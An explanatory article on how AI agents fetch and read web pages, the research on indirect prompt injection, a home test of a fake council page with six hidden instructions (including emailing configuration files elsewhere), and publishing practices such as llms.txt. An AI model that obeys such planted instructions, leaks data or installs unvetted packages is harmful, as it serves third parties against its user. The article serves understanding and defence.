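# Writing web pages for AI agents, and the risk of prompt injection

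## How an AI agent reads a web page

An AI agent is a language model that fetches web pages or uses other tools to carry out a user's task, such as answering a question or making a purchase. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such agents, and people who run websites have begun to write for them. Much of this writing makes information easier for software to find, such as a product's price. Some of it gives the model instructions, such as a sentence on a product page telling the agent to recommend the product. The model receives these instructions through the same channel as the price, and may obey them although its user never gave them. Security researchers call such text an indirect prompt injection.

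Four parties are involved when an agent reads a web page. The publisher, who may be a seller, controls the page or listing. The agent operator builds or runs the agent, and the user gives it the task. The platform, such as a marketplace, forum or search engine, hosts or ranks pages that other people write. Definitions of an agent vary. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and defines an agent as a system that does more than read pages and also keeps track of earlier turns, makes plans and changes its surroundings through tools. An assistant that looks up one page and answers barely meets that definition, but it reads the page through much the same steps as an agent that shops.

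### From the question to an answer or an action

Suppose a user asks what the local council charges to empty the bins. The model receives the question along with the operator's standing instructions and a list of tools it can call. *Web fetch tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes what the company's Claude models do next. Claude searches the web, selects the most promising results, fetches their full content and writes an answer, with citations if the operator has turned them on. For a general question, such as what makes a good software interface, Claude answers without fetching anything. A page's contents therefore matter only if the model decides to look something up and then chooses to open that page.

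An ordinary program fetches the page and returns its text, and a good deal can be lost by accident in the process. Anthropic's tool does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser, so it misses a charge that a script fills in after the page loads. It may also return a stored copy that shows last month's charge, and it cuts long pages short if the operator has set a limit. In newer versions, Claude can write a small program that filters the text before any of it enters the context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next words. Developers measure the context in tokens, which are roughly word fragments. Anthropic estimates that an average web page (10 kilobytes) takes about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000.

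Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Raw* records what the tool returns before any model interprets it. The output contained no styling code in any test. On a short HTML page, 81% of the returned text came before the first heading, most of it menus, image links and product listings. On a long page, the share was 97.5%. With no limit set, the tool still cut one page off after 20,696 characters, in the middle of a word. A fee listed near the bottom of such a page would be missing from the model's context, and the user might not be able to tell from the answer.

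In some products, a separate model summarises a page before the main model reads it. Agent Ecosystem Testing reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way, while Anthropic's fetch tool passes the page text straight to the main model. An earlier tester found that Claude Code's summarising model had received only styling code, a fault that did not recur with the fetch tool. Checking a page in one product therefore doesn't show whether it works in the other.

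Once the page's text is in the model's context, the model writes an answer or calls another tool to click a button, fill in a form or make a payment. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a loop in which software acts on the model's output, then adds the result to the model's context. Text from one page can still be in the context when the agent acts on a later page.

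### What each page representation keeps

Stripped text is only one page representation, or form in which a page can reach the model. *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide by Kulikowski and More on Google's web.dev site, describes three others: a screenshot, the HTML, and the accessibility tree. Browsers build the accessibility tree for screen readers. It lists each button, link and field with its role, name and state, and an accessibility snapshot is that list written out as text. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, shows one Wikipedia home page in all three forms. The HTML surrounds every link with tags and attributes, while the tree gives a link a line or two and labels some entries "visible".

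Hidden text is text that software can receive from a page but that a person viewing the page does not see. The representations differ most in how they treat it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) compared them most directly in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They selected 100 distinct instructions from more than 15,000 injected ones they had collected on live sites, then asked 13 models to summarize the pages in each of four representations. They checked all 5,200 runs by hand. The last two columns of the table come from their results; they did not test screenshots.

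| Page representation | What it keeps | What it loses | Signs that text is hidden | Instruction obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, in order | Markup, styling, comments | None | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | Words, tags, attributes, scripts, comments | Response headers, the page as drawn on screen | Present in the code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The HTML plus the headers that the server sends with it | The page as drawn on screen | Present, including placement in a header | 0.2% | 25.8% |
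| Accessibility snapshot | Roles, names and states of elements | Colour, size, most of the layout | Partial | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Screenshot | What a person sees in one window | Code, and anything further down the page | Hidden text mostly does not appear | – | – |

Models followed hidden instructions most often in plain text, because stripping the markup makes a hidden instruction look like any other sentence on the page. Small models did so in 8.0% of plain-text runs, and the other classes of model in 2.4% to 3.4%. The rates for HTML and raw responses are somewhat understated, because long inputs exceeded some models' context windows and the failed runs were counted as runs in which the model didn't follow the instruction. Excluding failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, still well below plain text. This correction is rough, because the small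 models failed most often and also followed the instructions most often. These results are for bare models summarizing pages. A deployed agent has its operator's safeguards, but it also has tools that can do damage if it follows a hidden instruction.

The signs that text is hidden are less reliable than the table may suggest. HTML can include an explicit rule not to display a block, but site designers often keep such rules in a separate file, and then the HTML holds only a class name that means nothing by itself. An accessibility snapshot normally leaves out text that the styling removes from display, but it does not record colours, so white text on a white background looks normal in it. A screenshot is closest to what a person sees, but *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button that an HTML-reading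 agent already has in its context. Having the HTML in context also exposes the agent to content that is off-screen or invisible to people.

Operators choose how to represent a page mostly based on cost and accuracy. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a single form field, for a parcel's weight, that took over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility snapshot. However, *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that the more capable models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, completed more tasks with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with HTML. As models improve, operators therefore have some reason to return to HTML, which exposes more hidden text but also more evidence that it is hidden.

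Many agents now combine representations of a page, and Kulikowski and More describe them checking the list of elements against a picture of it. A small test in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) gives no sign that adding a picture protects agents from planted instructions. Attacks on a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent in a simulated calendar succeeded in 9 of 104 runs when the agent had only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also had a screenshot. A test this small could easily miss a modest benefit, but it would probably have shown a large one.

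### One stream for instructions and data

Better formatting cannot prevent prompt injection, because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. A redesign in the 1980s stopped this by sending control signals over a separate channel.

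A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question, the fetched page and its own working notes as one stream of tokens. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label each passage by its source, such as the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output less authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how closely a model's internal representation of a passage's source matches its tag. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, which they call role probes, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tag.

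They then ran the probes over a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The score therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label. That case study used one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most. On this account, an agent gives an instruction on a web page more authority if it sounds like a user wrote it.

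In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why the usual defence against SQL injection does not work against prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and poorly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation distinguishes an instruction from a fact. Training and labelling can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they do not create that distinction, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. In a post that month, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI similarly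 wrote that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types text to the model to try to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker changes something that the system will later take in, such as a web page, an email or a CV, and waits for somebody else's agent to fetch it. NIST also distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs, which is access to the model's input box for the direct form and control over an outside source for the indirect form.

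Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, before it had a name, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits the report to Jon Cefalu. The flaw became public on 11 September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed it. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were building prompts by joining users' text to their own. Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data as separate inputs, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not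 impossible, with the existing design of language models.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection. Most people had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues argued that when a model retrieves outside material, processing it comes close to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, which could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. The possible harms they list include data theft and fraud, as well as less obvious ones such as false summaries, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertisements. "Prompt injection" has since come to mean mainly the indirect form. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as the work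 of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which would exclude Goodside's examples.

### A council page with six instructions

Adrian Saxton tried the whole sequence in September 2026 on a multi-agent system that he runs at home. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections, which he published briefly and took down after the test. A person who opened the page saw an annual subscription of £52, a £40 charge for a second bin, and a collection day of Tuesday for northern households and Thursday for southern ones.

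The page also held six instructions for AI assistants. Saxton hid one each in an HTML comment, a block that the styling removed from display, white text on a white background, an image's alternative text, and a single-pixel element hidden from screen readers. The sixth was a visible note to AI assistants. Together, the instructions asked an assistant to create a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and tell him that the subscription was free.

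Four of the six instructions reached the model. A text extractor keeps the words between HTML tags and ignores styling, so the undisplayed block, the white text, the tiny element and the visible note all arrived as the same plain text as the collection days. The extractor dropped the comment and the alternative text because it does not treat either as text between tags. Whether an instruction got through did not depend on how dangerous or well hidden it was. If the model had received the HTML instead, it would have got all six, along with any styling code in the page. A screenshot would have shown only the visible note.

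Saxton asked about the bins in three ways: from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the right charges and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, message or agent.

Three clean runs are weak evidence, because a system that obeyed at 3.9%, the average plain-text rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, would still pass all three about 89% of the time. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* reports that, in a test with one hidden line of text, one of the twelve assistants obeyed it and three warned the user. Saxton does not rely on refusals, since the next page will use different words, but on a rule outside the model that blocks risky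 tools once the agent has received a page.

### Informing, persuading and commanding

The council page also shows that a page can influence an agent in different ways. The £52 charge is information, a factual claim that the agent can check against another source. If the page had called the subscription the best value in the county, that would have been persuasion, which offers a reason to prefer something but leaves the user's task unchanged. The request to report the service as free is a command to the agent, and following it would replace part of the user's task with what the publisher wants. Chu traces every tool-level attack in the survey to misplaced trust, and a command succeeds for the same reason, because the agent gives a stranger's text the authority of its user or operator.

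In practice the categories overlap. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which relies on plausible pretexts, more than direct orders to drop the task. One recurring text in Khodayari and colleagues' collection both declares its page the authoritative source on a topic and tells the model to distrust all others. A page can also do harm without containing a command. If the council page had listed the charge as £0, a user who relied on it would have been misled just as badly as if an agent had obeyed the planted instruction.

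No single party sees the whole exchange. The publisher writes the text but usually does not know the form in which an agent will receive it. The agent's operator, who does not control the text, chooses that form and the model. The user usually sees only the agent's answer. A platform may also carry text that neither it nor the seller wrote, such as a customer's review on a product listing.

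## Publishing pages in forms that agents can read

All three of Saxton's agents reported the council's charges correctly because the page listed the charges in ordinary text. A publisher can also supply the same facts as structured data, in a Markdown copy, through a product feed or through a tool that the agent calls. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for ordinary text. Each extra copy takes work to maintain and can mislead an agent if the publisher updates one copy but not another.

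### Text, headings and tables in the HTML

Vercel, which sells web hosting, and the research lab ora.ai ran the most direct test in the summer of 2026. They served one documentation site in 19 configurations, planted answers on five topics, and tried to retrieve each answer with two programs, only one of which ran the page's scripts. In one configuration, the answers appeared only after a script ran, and the program that didn't run scripts failed all five times. In two others, the server refused agents with a 403 error, and both programs failed every time. Both programs retrieved every answer in the remaining 16.

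Adding Markdown copies, structured data or llms.txt made no difference in this test, because plain HTML already scored 100%. The test checked only whether the answer was in the returned text, so it did not measure whether those extras help an agent find the right page or understand it. The results do show that the server should first send the important facts in the HTML itself and not block the agent.

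Scripts are easy to overlook because a page that depends on them can still do well in search. Google's guide to its generative AI search features says that Google can process JavaScript content as long as the site doesn't block it. Anthropic's fetch tool cannot, so a page that Google reads in full may appear empty to the tool.

Publishers sometimes block agents that they want to reach. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch, on the 10,000 most popular sites. Of the 6,368 sites that served the file, 16.8% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Another 715 sites refused to serve robots.txt. These refusals come from the server or its firewall, so a publisher who reads only the robots.txt file will not notice them.

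Google recommends semantic HTML, in which tags identify each part of the page, mainly because it helps people who use screen readers. Google does not require it for search, and says pages don't need to be broken into small pieces for AI. An agent that receives an accessibility snapshot gets the headings and their levels, but one that receives plain text gets the words of a table without its grid. A cell containing only "52" may then be far from its column heading, "£ per year", in the text the model receives. Writing "£52 a year" in the cell avoids the problem. This advice follows from how text extraction works, and neither Google nor Vercel measured its effect.

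### Structured data

Structured data presents a page's facts in a form that software can read without interpreting prose. It usually uses the schema.org vocabulary. For the council's bin service, it would include a name, a price of 52.00 and a currency of GBP. Publishers commonly write it in a format called JSON-LD and put it in a script block in the page.

The best-documented use of structured data is in search engines. Google uses it for rich results, which are search listings with extra details such as a price or a rating. Google says in its guide that generative AI search does not require structured data and that no special markup for AI search exists. Vercel recommends JSON-LD but did not measure any gain in agents' accuracy from it. Vercel also warns that some converters drop script blocks when they turn a page into text. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep structured data for search,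 but the price also has to be in the visible text.

### Markdown copies

Markdown is plain text with light marks for headings, links and lists. A Markdown copy of a page leaves out the menus, scripts and styling, which can make up most of what an agent receives from the original page.

Vercel and ora.ai recorded 1,033 agent runs on 25 sites, in which 65.1% of 3,470 page fetches requested Markdown. The rate may depend heavily on the software around each model, which can request a format by default. A shorter Markdown page should cost the agent's operator less and leave more room in the model's context, but Vercel did not measure either effect. Google says its search does not use Markdown copies of pages.

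A server can offer the Markdown copy at a separate address, usually the page's address with ".md" added. It can also return Markdown from the original address when the client requests it. The server then has to label the response as Markdown and tell caches to store the two versions separately. Otherwise, a person may get the Markdown and an agent the HTML.

Some publishers tell agents where to find a page's Markdown copy. Klubochkina and Turner (2026), in *Which AI actually reads your site?*, put a line near the top of the page that gives AI agents the address of its Markdown version. The address ends in "ref=hint", so the site can identify visits that came through that line in its logs. The line is addressed to a model, but it only gives the location of the same content and doesn't try to change the user's task. hrbrmstr (2026), in *What 100 Cybersecurity Vendors Tell AI Agents*, instead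 opens the Markdown copy with a link to the original, so anyone can compare the two.

### The llms.txt file

An agent has to find a Markdown copy before it can use it. On 3 September 2024, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI lab Answer.AI, proposed that sites publish a short Markdown file listing the pages most useful to a language model (Howard, 2024, */llms.txt*). He argued that a site's authors know which of its pages belong in a model's context, which software cannot easily work out.

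The only part that the format requires is a title. After it come a short summary marked as a quotation, any further notes, and lists of links under second-level headings. Each link may have a description. A file for the council might look like this:

    # Example Council

    > Bin collections and recycling for households in the Example district.

    Collection days differ between northern and southern addresses.

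    ## Bins

    - [Charges](/bins/charges.md): annual subscription and second-bin fee
    - [Collection days](/bins/days.md): by area, with holiday changes

    ## Optional

    - [Council news](/news/index.md): announcements from the past year

The example leaves out the charges, so the council has one fewer copy to update when they change. Atalaya AI's *llms.txt guide* (2026) recommends full addresses instead of the short paths shown here, so the links still work when a tool reads the file on its own. Some sites also publish llms-full.txt, a companion file that contains the text of the pages and not just links to them.

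Howard revised the proposal in August 2026 as *The /llms.txt file, v2*. The accompanying note, *Changes* (2026), reports that publishers most often asked for a way to lead agents to the file. Under the first version, an agent had to guess the file's address. A page can now include machine-readable links, in its HTML or in the server's headers, to the llms.txt file that covers it and to its own Markdown copy. An llms.txt file can also be placed in a folder to cover only the pages under that folder, which suits a large site whose departments publish separately.

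The first version came with a tool that pasted the linked pages into a single context and could skip those under "Optional". In the revision, Howard instead expects agents to read or search the file and fetch only the pages they need, so "Optional" is now a convention with no special effect.

### How many sites publish llms.txt

Estimates of llms.txt adoption range from about 1% to 34%, mostly because the studies looked at different kinds of site. PPC Land (2026) reports the count by Originality.ai, which tracks more than 3 million sites. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) randomly sampled the hosts that this web archive can fetch, and Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) checked the most popular domains. Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* (2026) covers sites that use the company's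 analytics, and *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) covers companies that offer programming interfaces (APIs).

| Study | Sites checked | When (2026) | Share with a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai, in PPC Land | More than 3 million sites | May | At most 1.2% (36,120 files) |
| Rankability | 1,000 most popular domains | September | 9.3% confirmed, 47.4% unknown |
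| Rankability | 10,000 most popular domains | September | 8.3% confirmed, 42.1% unknown |
| AnswerIndex | 10,000 most popular domains | November | 11.3% |
| Common Crawl | About 4.9 million addresses, nearly all sampled at random | July | 11.7% |
| Ahrefs | 137,210 domains using its analytics | May | 28% |
| *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* | 26,886 API providers' hosts that responded | November | 28.2% |
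| hrbrmstr | 100 cybersecurity vendors | September | 34% |

Common Crawl's better-known figure of 584,107 is a count of files, not sites. It includes both llms.txt and llms-full.txt, so a site with both is counted twice, and dividing the figure by the number of sites on the web would not give a meaningful rate. Most of the gap between Common Crawl's 11.7% and Originality.ai's 1.2% probably comes from which sites each project checks. The website builder Wix produced 41% of the files in Common Crawl's collection, but excluding Wix would still give a rate of about 7%.

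Rankability's 9.3% is a minimum. Of the top 1,000 domains, 93 had a file, 433 had none, and 474 blocked the check or gave an unclear response. Among the 526 clear results, the rate is 17.7%. If every unknown domain had a file, the overall rate would be 56.7%. Rankability also requested a nonexistent file from each responding site, to catch servers that return a page for any address. That may partly explain why it confirmed 830 files in the top 10,000, while AnswerIndex counted 1,129 two months later.

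Many site owners did not deliberately choose to publish these files. Common Crawl traced 68% of its collection to templates, mostly from site builders and plugins. All in One SEO, a WordPress plugin with 3 million installations, writes the file by default, according to webhosting.today (2026). Its files have a median of 138 links and no summary, so they are closer to a list of every page than to Howard's short guide. Nearly 23% of all the files have no links in the proper format. Others still contain placeholders such as "[Insert company name]", presumably because somebody pasted in an unfinished chatbot draft.

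### Who reads llms.txt

Ahrefs found that about 38,000 of the 137,210 domains it studied had a valid llms.txt file, and that 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Other publications often misreport this result. Lumar's *llms.txt*, for example, reports that 97% of 137,000 files received no request from an AI bot, but 137,000 is the number of domains, and the unrequested files had no requests from people or ordinary crawlers either.

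The other 3% of files drew about 22,000 requests. Known AI bots made 19.5% of them, and Ahrefs' own crawlers made 10.6%. Agents and the services built for them made 10.5%, while bots that fetch pages for AI search made 1.1%. Claude Code made more requests than any AI search or assistant bot. These figures overstate use, because a bot can fetch a file and do nothing with it.

Google Search does not use llms.txt, according to its guide. But Google's Gemini team publishes an llms.txt file for its developer documentation, and Chrome's Lighthouse, a tool that tests websites, checks for one. Ahrefs quotes Google's John Mueller, who says the file is "not done for search" and calls it a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish the file for their own developers, PPC Land reports, but both direct site owners to robots.txt for managing crawlers.

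Agents demonstrably use llms.txt for programming. In Vercel's 1,033 runs, agents reached an llms.txt file 329 times, and in 120 of those runs the final answer came from the file. They followed a link to the file in 86% of fetches and guessed its address in the rest. Ahrefs, by contrast, saw no AI bot request a file that did not exist. Agents are therefore unlikely to find a file that nothing links to.

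These results are compatible because Ahrefs and Vercel counted different things. Ahrefs counted files on all kinds of sites, including many that no agent had any reason to visit that month. Vercel counted tasks that sent agents to particular sites, and six of those sites, including Stripe and Zapier, accounted for two thirds of the runs. Vercel's traces show that agents use the file when they find it, but not that they would have done worse without it. Many would probably have found the same answer in the documentation, which they reached in 83% of runs.

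A company with a large body of technical documentation therefore has a fair case for publishing llms.txt. For instance, Open MPI's *LLM-friendly documentation artifacts* describes how this open-source project uses the file to direct coding assistants to the reference pages for the right version of its software. A shop or a council has little reason to expect a benefit yet. There is almost no evidence that the file makes a site more visible in AI search. *How Cats.txt Showed LLMs.txt Evidence Is GEO Astrology* (Williams-Cook, 2026) describes how a joke standard called cats.txt was recommended on equally weak evidence.

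### Product feeds and tools for agents

A product feed is a file or data connection through which a seller sends a platform its product titles, prices and stock levels. Sellers send feeds to Google mainly through Merchant Center, and Google says in its guide that feeds can help products appear in AI responses as well as in other search results. Google gives no figure for the effect, but it does at least confirm that it reads the feeds. An agent that relies on the platform's data may never open the seller's own page.

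A site can also offer tools that an agent calls directly. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside services. WebMCP is a proposal to do something similar in the browser. A page would declare functions, such as searching stock or adding an item to the basket, and an agent in the browser could call them instead of finding and clicking the right buttons. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* gives a working example of an MCP server, through which the company's site checker offers a scanning tool that any compatible agent can run. For shopping, Google mentions the Universal Commerce Protocol as an emerging way for its search agents to do more.

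There is some evidence so far on whether agents look for such tools, but little on whether the tools help. On seven sites that published a machine-readable description of their API, agents in Vercel's study fetched it in 21% of runs. Vercel did not record whether they then completed a task with it. The supply of tools also exceeds demand. Almost 45% of the files that Common Crawl collected mention MCP, nearly all because Wix automatically adds a line about its own service. Tools make most sense on sites where agents need to do something, such as book or buy. A readable page is enough when the user only wants information, such as the bin charges.

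### When copies disagree

Suppose a shop raises a price from £52 to £60 at noon, but its feed updates at midnight. For twelve hours, an agent that compares products from the feed will report £52, while an agent that reads the page will report £60, the price the user will find at the checkout. Both agents report their source correctly, but the user cannot tell why they differ. To an outsider, the accidental mismatch can also look as if the site is deliberately showing agents different content. The most reliable fix is to generate the page, the structured data, the Markdown copy and the feed from a single record, so that one change updates them all.

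An llms.txt file can misstate a site's crawler rules. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files with text denying access to its crawler, then checked the same sites' robots.txt files, which its crawler follows. None of the 31 sites it could check blocked the crawler in robots.txt, although 11 excluded a few paths. One llms.txt file listed the crawler as blocked "as of June 2026", while the site's robots.txt allowed it. Writing such rules in llms.txt does not opt a site out of crawling, because the file does not control access.

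An out-of-date reference can do more damage than an out-of-date price, because an agent may install the software it names. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files from defence contractors and large companies. Researchers found that 120 of the files named a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when a machine ran them. The first report, from a Fortune 500 company, arrived within an hour, and dozens more followed. Coding agents, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, had installed the packages. They had followed official documentation that no attacker had altered, but that pointed to names the companies did not own.

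Deliberate instructions to the model are rarer. Common Crawl's word search found 3,793 files with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional commands, such as an instruction to recommend the publisher's product every time. Ten files matched the pattern of a classic prompt injection. Common Crawl's staff read all ten and judged four to be genuine, though these appeared to be tests or jokes by technically skilled people. The security company Signals Corps read the responses of 113,457 sites in October 2026 and found two injection attempts, according to the summary published alongside Andrews (2026), *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*. Both studies found few injection attempts, but they are not independent because both used Common Crawl's archives. A word search also misses any instruction phrased in an unexpected way.

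A low count today does not make the file safe to trust. As webhosting.today points out, Howard's format has no signature or other way to show that the publisher wrote the text, so anyone who gains access to the site can change it. Ahrefs advises publishers to treat the file like code by restricting who can edit it, setting an alert for changes, and keeping the contents to plain links and descriptions.

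### A check that a publisher can run

The following check takes about an hour for a small site. It needs a terminal and access to the server's logs.

1. Choose five facts that would matter to a user, such as a price, a delivery charge or an opening time, and write down the correct values.
2. Fetch each page without a browser, for example with `curl -sL` followed by its address, and search the output for the fact. If the fact is missing, a script probably adds it later.
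3. Look in the server logs for visits from AI companies' crawlers, and confirm that they received status 200 and not 403. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the network addresses that their crawlers use. Vercel warns that a test from a laptop cannot settle this, because blocking services judge a request largely by where it comes from.
4. Compare the five facts across the visible page, the structured data, the Markdown copy, the feed and any tool's response. Correct the process that produced a mismatch as well as the wrong value.
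5. If the site has an llms.txt file, fetch it and read it. Status 200 is not enough, because 40% of the successful responses that Common Crawl received were ordinary HTML pages and another 11% were robots.txt files. specification.website's */llms.txt* also recommends checking that the site's pages link to the file.
6. Open every link in that file, and confirm that every package and domain it names exists and belongs to the expected owner. Delete any sentence that tells a model what to recommend or conclude.
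7. Give an agent only the llms.txt file, or the home page if there is no such file, and ask it for the five facts. Repeat the test in a second product, since products process pages differently, and compare both sets of answers with the values from step 1.

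## Wording a page so that AI search cites it

A page that agents can read may still never appear in their answers. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a page so that AI search tools cite or recommend it more often. Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and notes that people often treat the first study's figure, a gain of up to 40%, as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The figure measures something much narrower, and most later tests of the same edits found little or no gain.

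### Three stages and how to measure them

An AI search tool has to retrieve a page before it can cite it, and a cited page may supply most of the answer or only one detail. An edit can help at one of these stages and do harm at another. Suppose a tool runs a search for half of all questions about bin charges, retrieves the council's page in 20% of those searches, and cites the page 30% of the times it retrieves it. The tool then cites the page in 3% of answers. A rewrite that raises the citation rate to 60% but cuts the retrieval rate to 8% lowers the total to 2.4%. Researchers who gave the page directly to the model would miss the drop in retrieval and find that citations had doubled.

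For retrieval, researchers count how often a page reaches the tool's list of candidates. For citation, they count how often the answer links to the page, or how early the link comes. For influence on the answer, the best-known measure is the page's share of the words. Take an answer of three sentences that draws on a council page and a newspaper:

| Sentence | Words | Source cited | Position weight |
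|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Council | 0.72 |
| 2 | 30 | Newspaper | 0.51 |
| 3 | 10 | Both | 0.37 |

The two sources split the last sentence, so the council has 25 of the 60 words, or 41.7%. The position-adjusted version gives more weight to early sentences, because readers are more likely to see them. Each sentence's weight is e^(−position / number of sentences). The council's weighted total is 20 × 0.72 + 5 × 0.37, or about 16.2, and the newspaper's is about 17.2. Dividing the council's total by the sum of the two gives it 48.4%. The shares always total 100%, so one source can gain only if another loses. Neither version counts readers or visits.

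### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced both the name and these measures. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

Unedited pages had an average position-adjusted share of 19.3%, close to the 20% that five equal sources would each get. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, making the prose smoother to 24.7%, and citing sources to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The widely cited 40% is the relative gain from adding quotations, equal to 7.9 percentage points.

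The model was given the five pages, so the experiment did not test retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried the edits on Perplexity, a commercial AI search tool, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. But as Martinez points out, they uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity did not have to find them either. They also did not require the additions to be true. One of their sample edits adds a claim that robots' involvement at work rose 70%, without giving a source.

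A page can also influence an answer by being more convincing to the model than pages that disagree with it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web paragraphs supporting each answer. They showed a model one paragraph for each answer, in both orders, and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win-rate is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported. They tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

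Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had a neutral or negative effect. Stating at the top which question the text addressed raised the win-rate substantially, although it added no evidence. They also asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings had little relation to the win-rates. A publisher therefore can't learn much by asking a chatbot which of two drafts is more convincing.

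*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) retested most of the original edits on more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of its six subject areas were product recommendation (retail, video games and books) and three were question answering (web, news and debate). It measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the edit. With GPT-4o mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject area gave a statistically significant gain, all in product recommendation. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. Adding statistics moved pages on debate questions 0.80 places later on average.

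The most effective edit to retail pages was adding a short Markdown summary at the top, which moved the citation up by 0.36 places. Moving the unedited page to the top of the model's list of sources raised its citation by 2.77 places. This is a position effect, a change in an item's chance of being chosen caused only by where it appears. The gains from editing shrank as more competing pages adopted the same edit.

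### Experiments in 2026

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, so their models had little but the wording to go on. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested the effect of naming the source. When two sources gave conflicting facts, the 13 models generally preferred a government to a newspaper, and a newspaper to an individual or a social media user. The named source therefore affects which claim a model favors, even if references within a text have little effect. A publisher can use this only by stating accurately who wrote the page.

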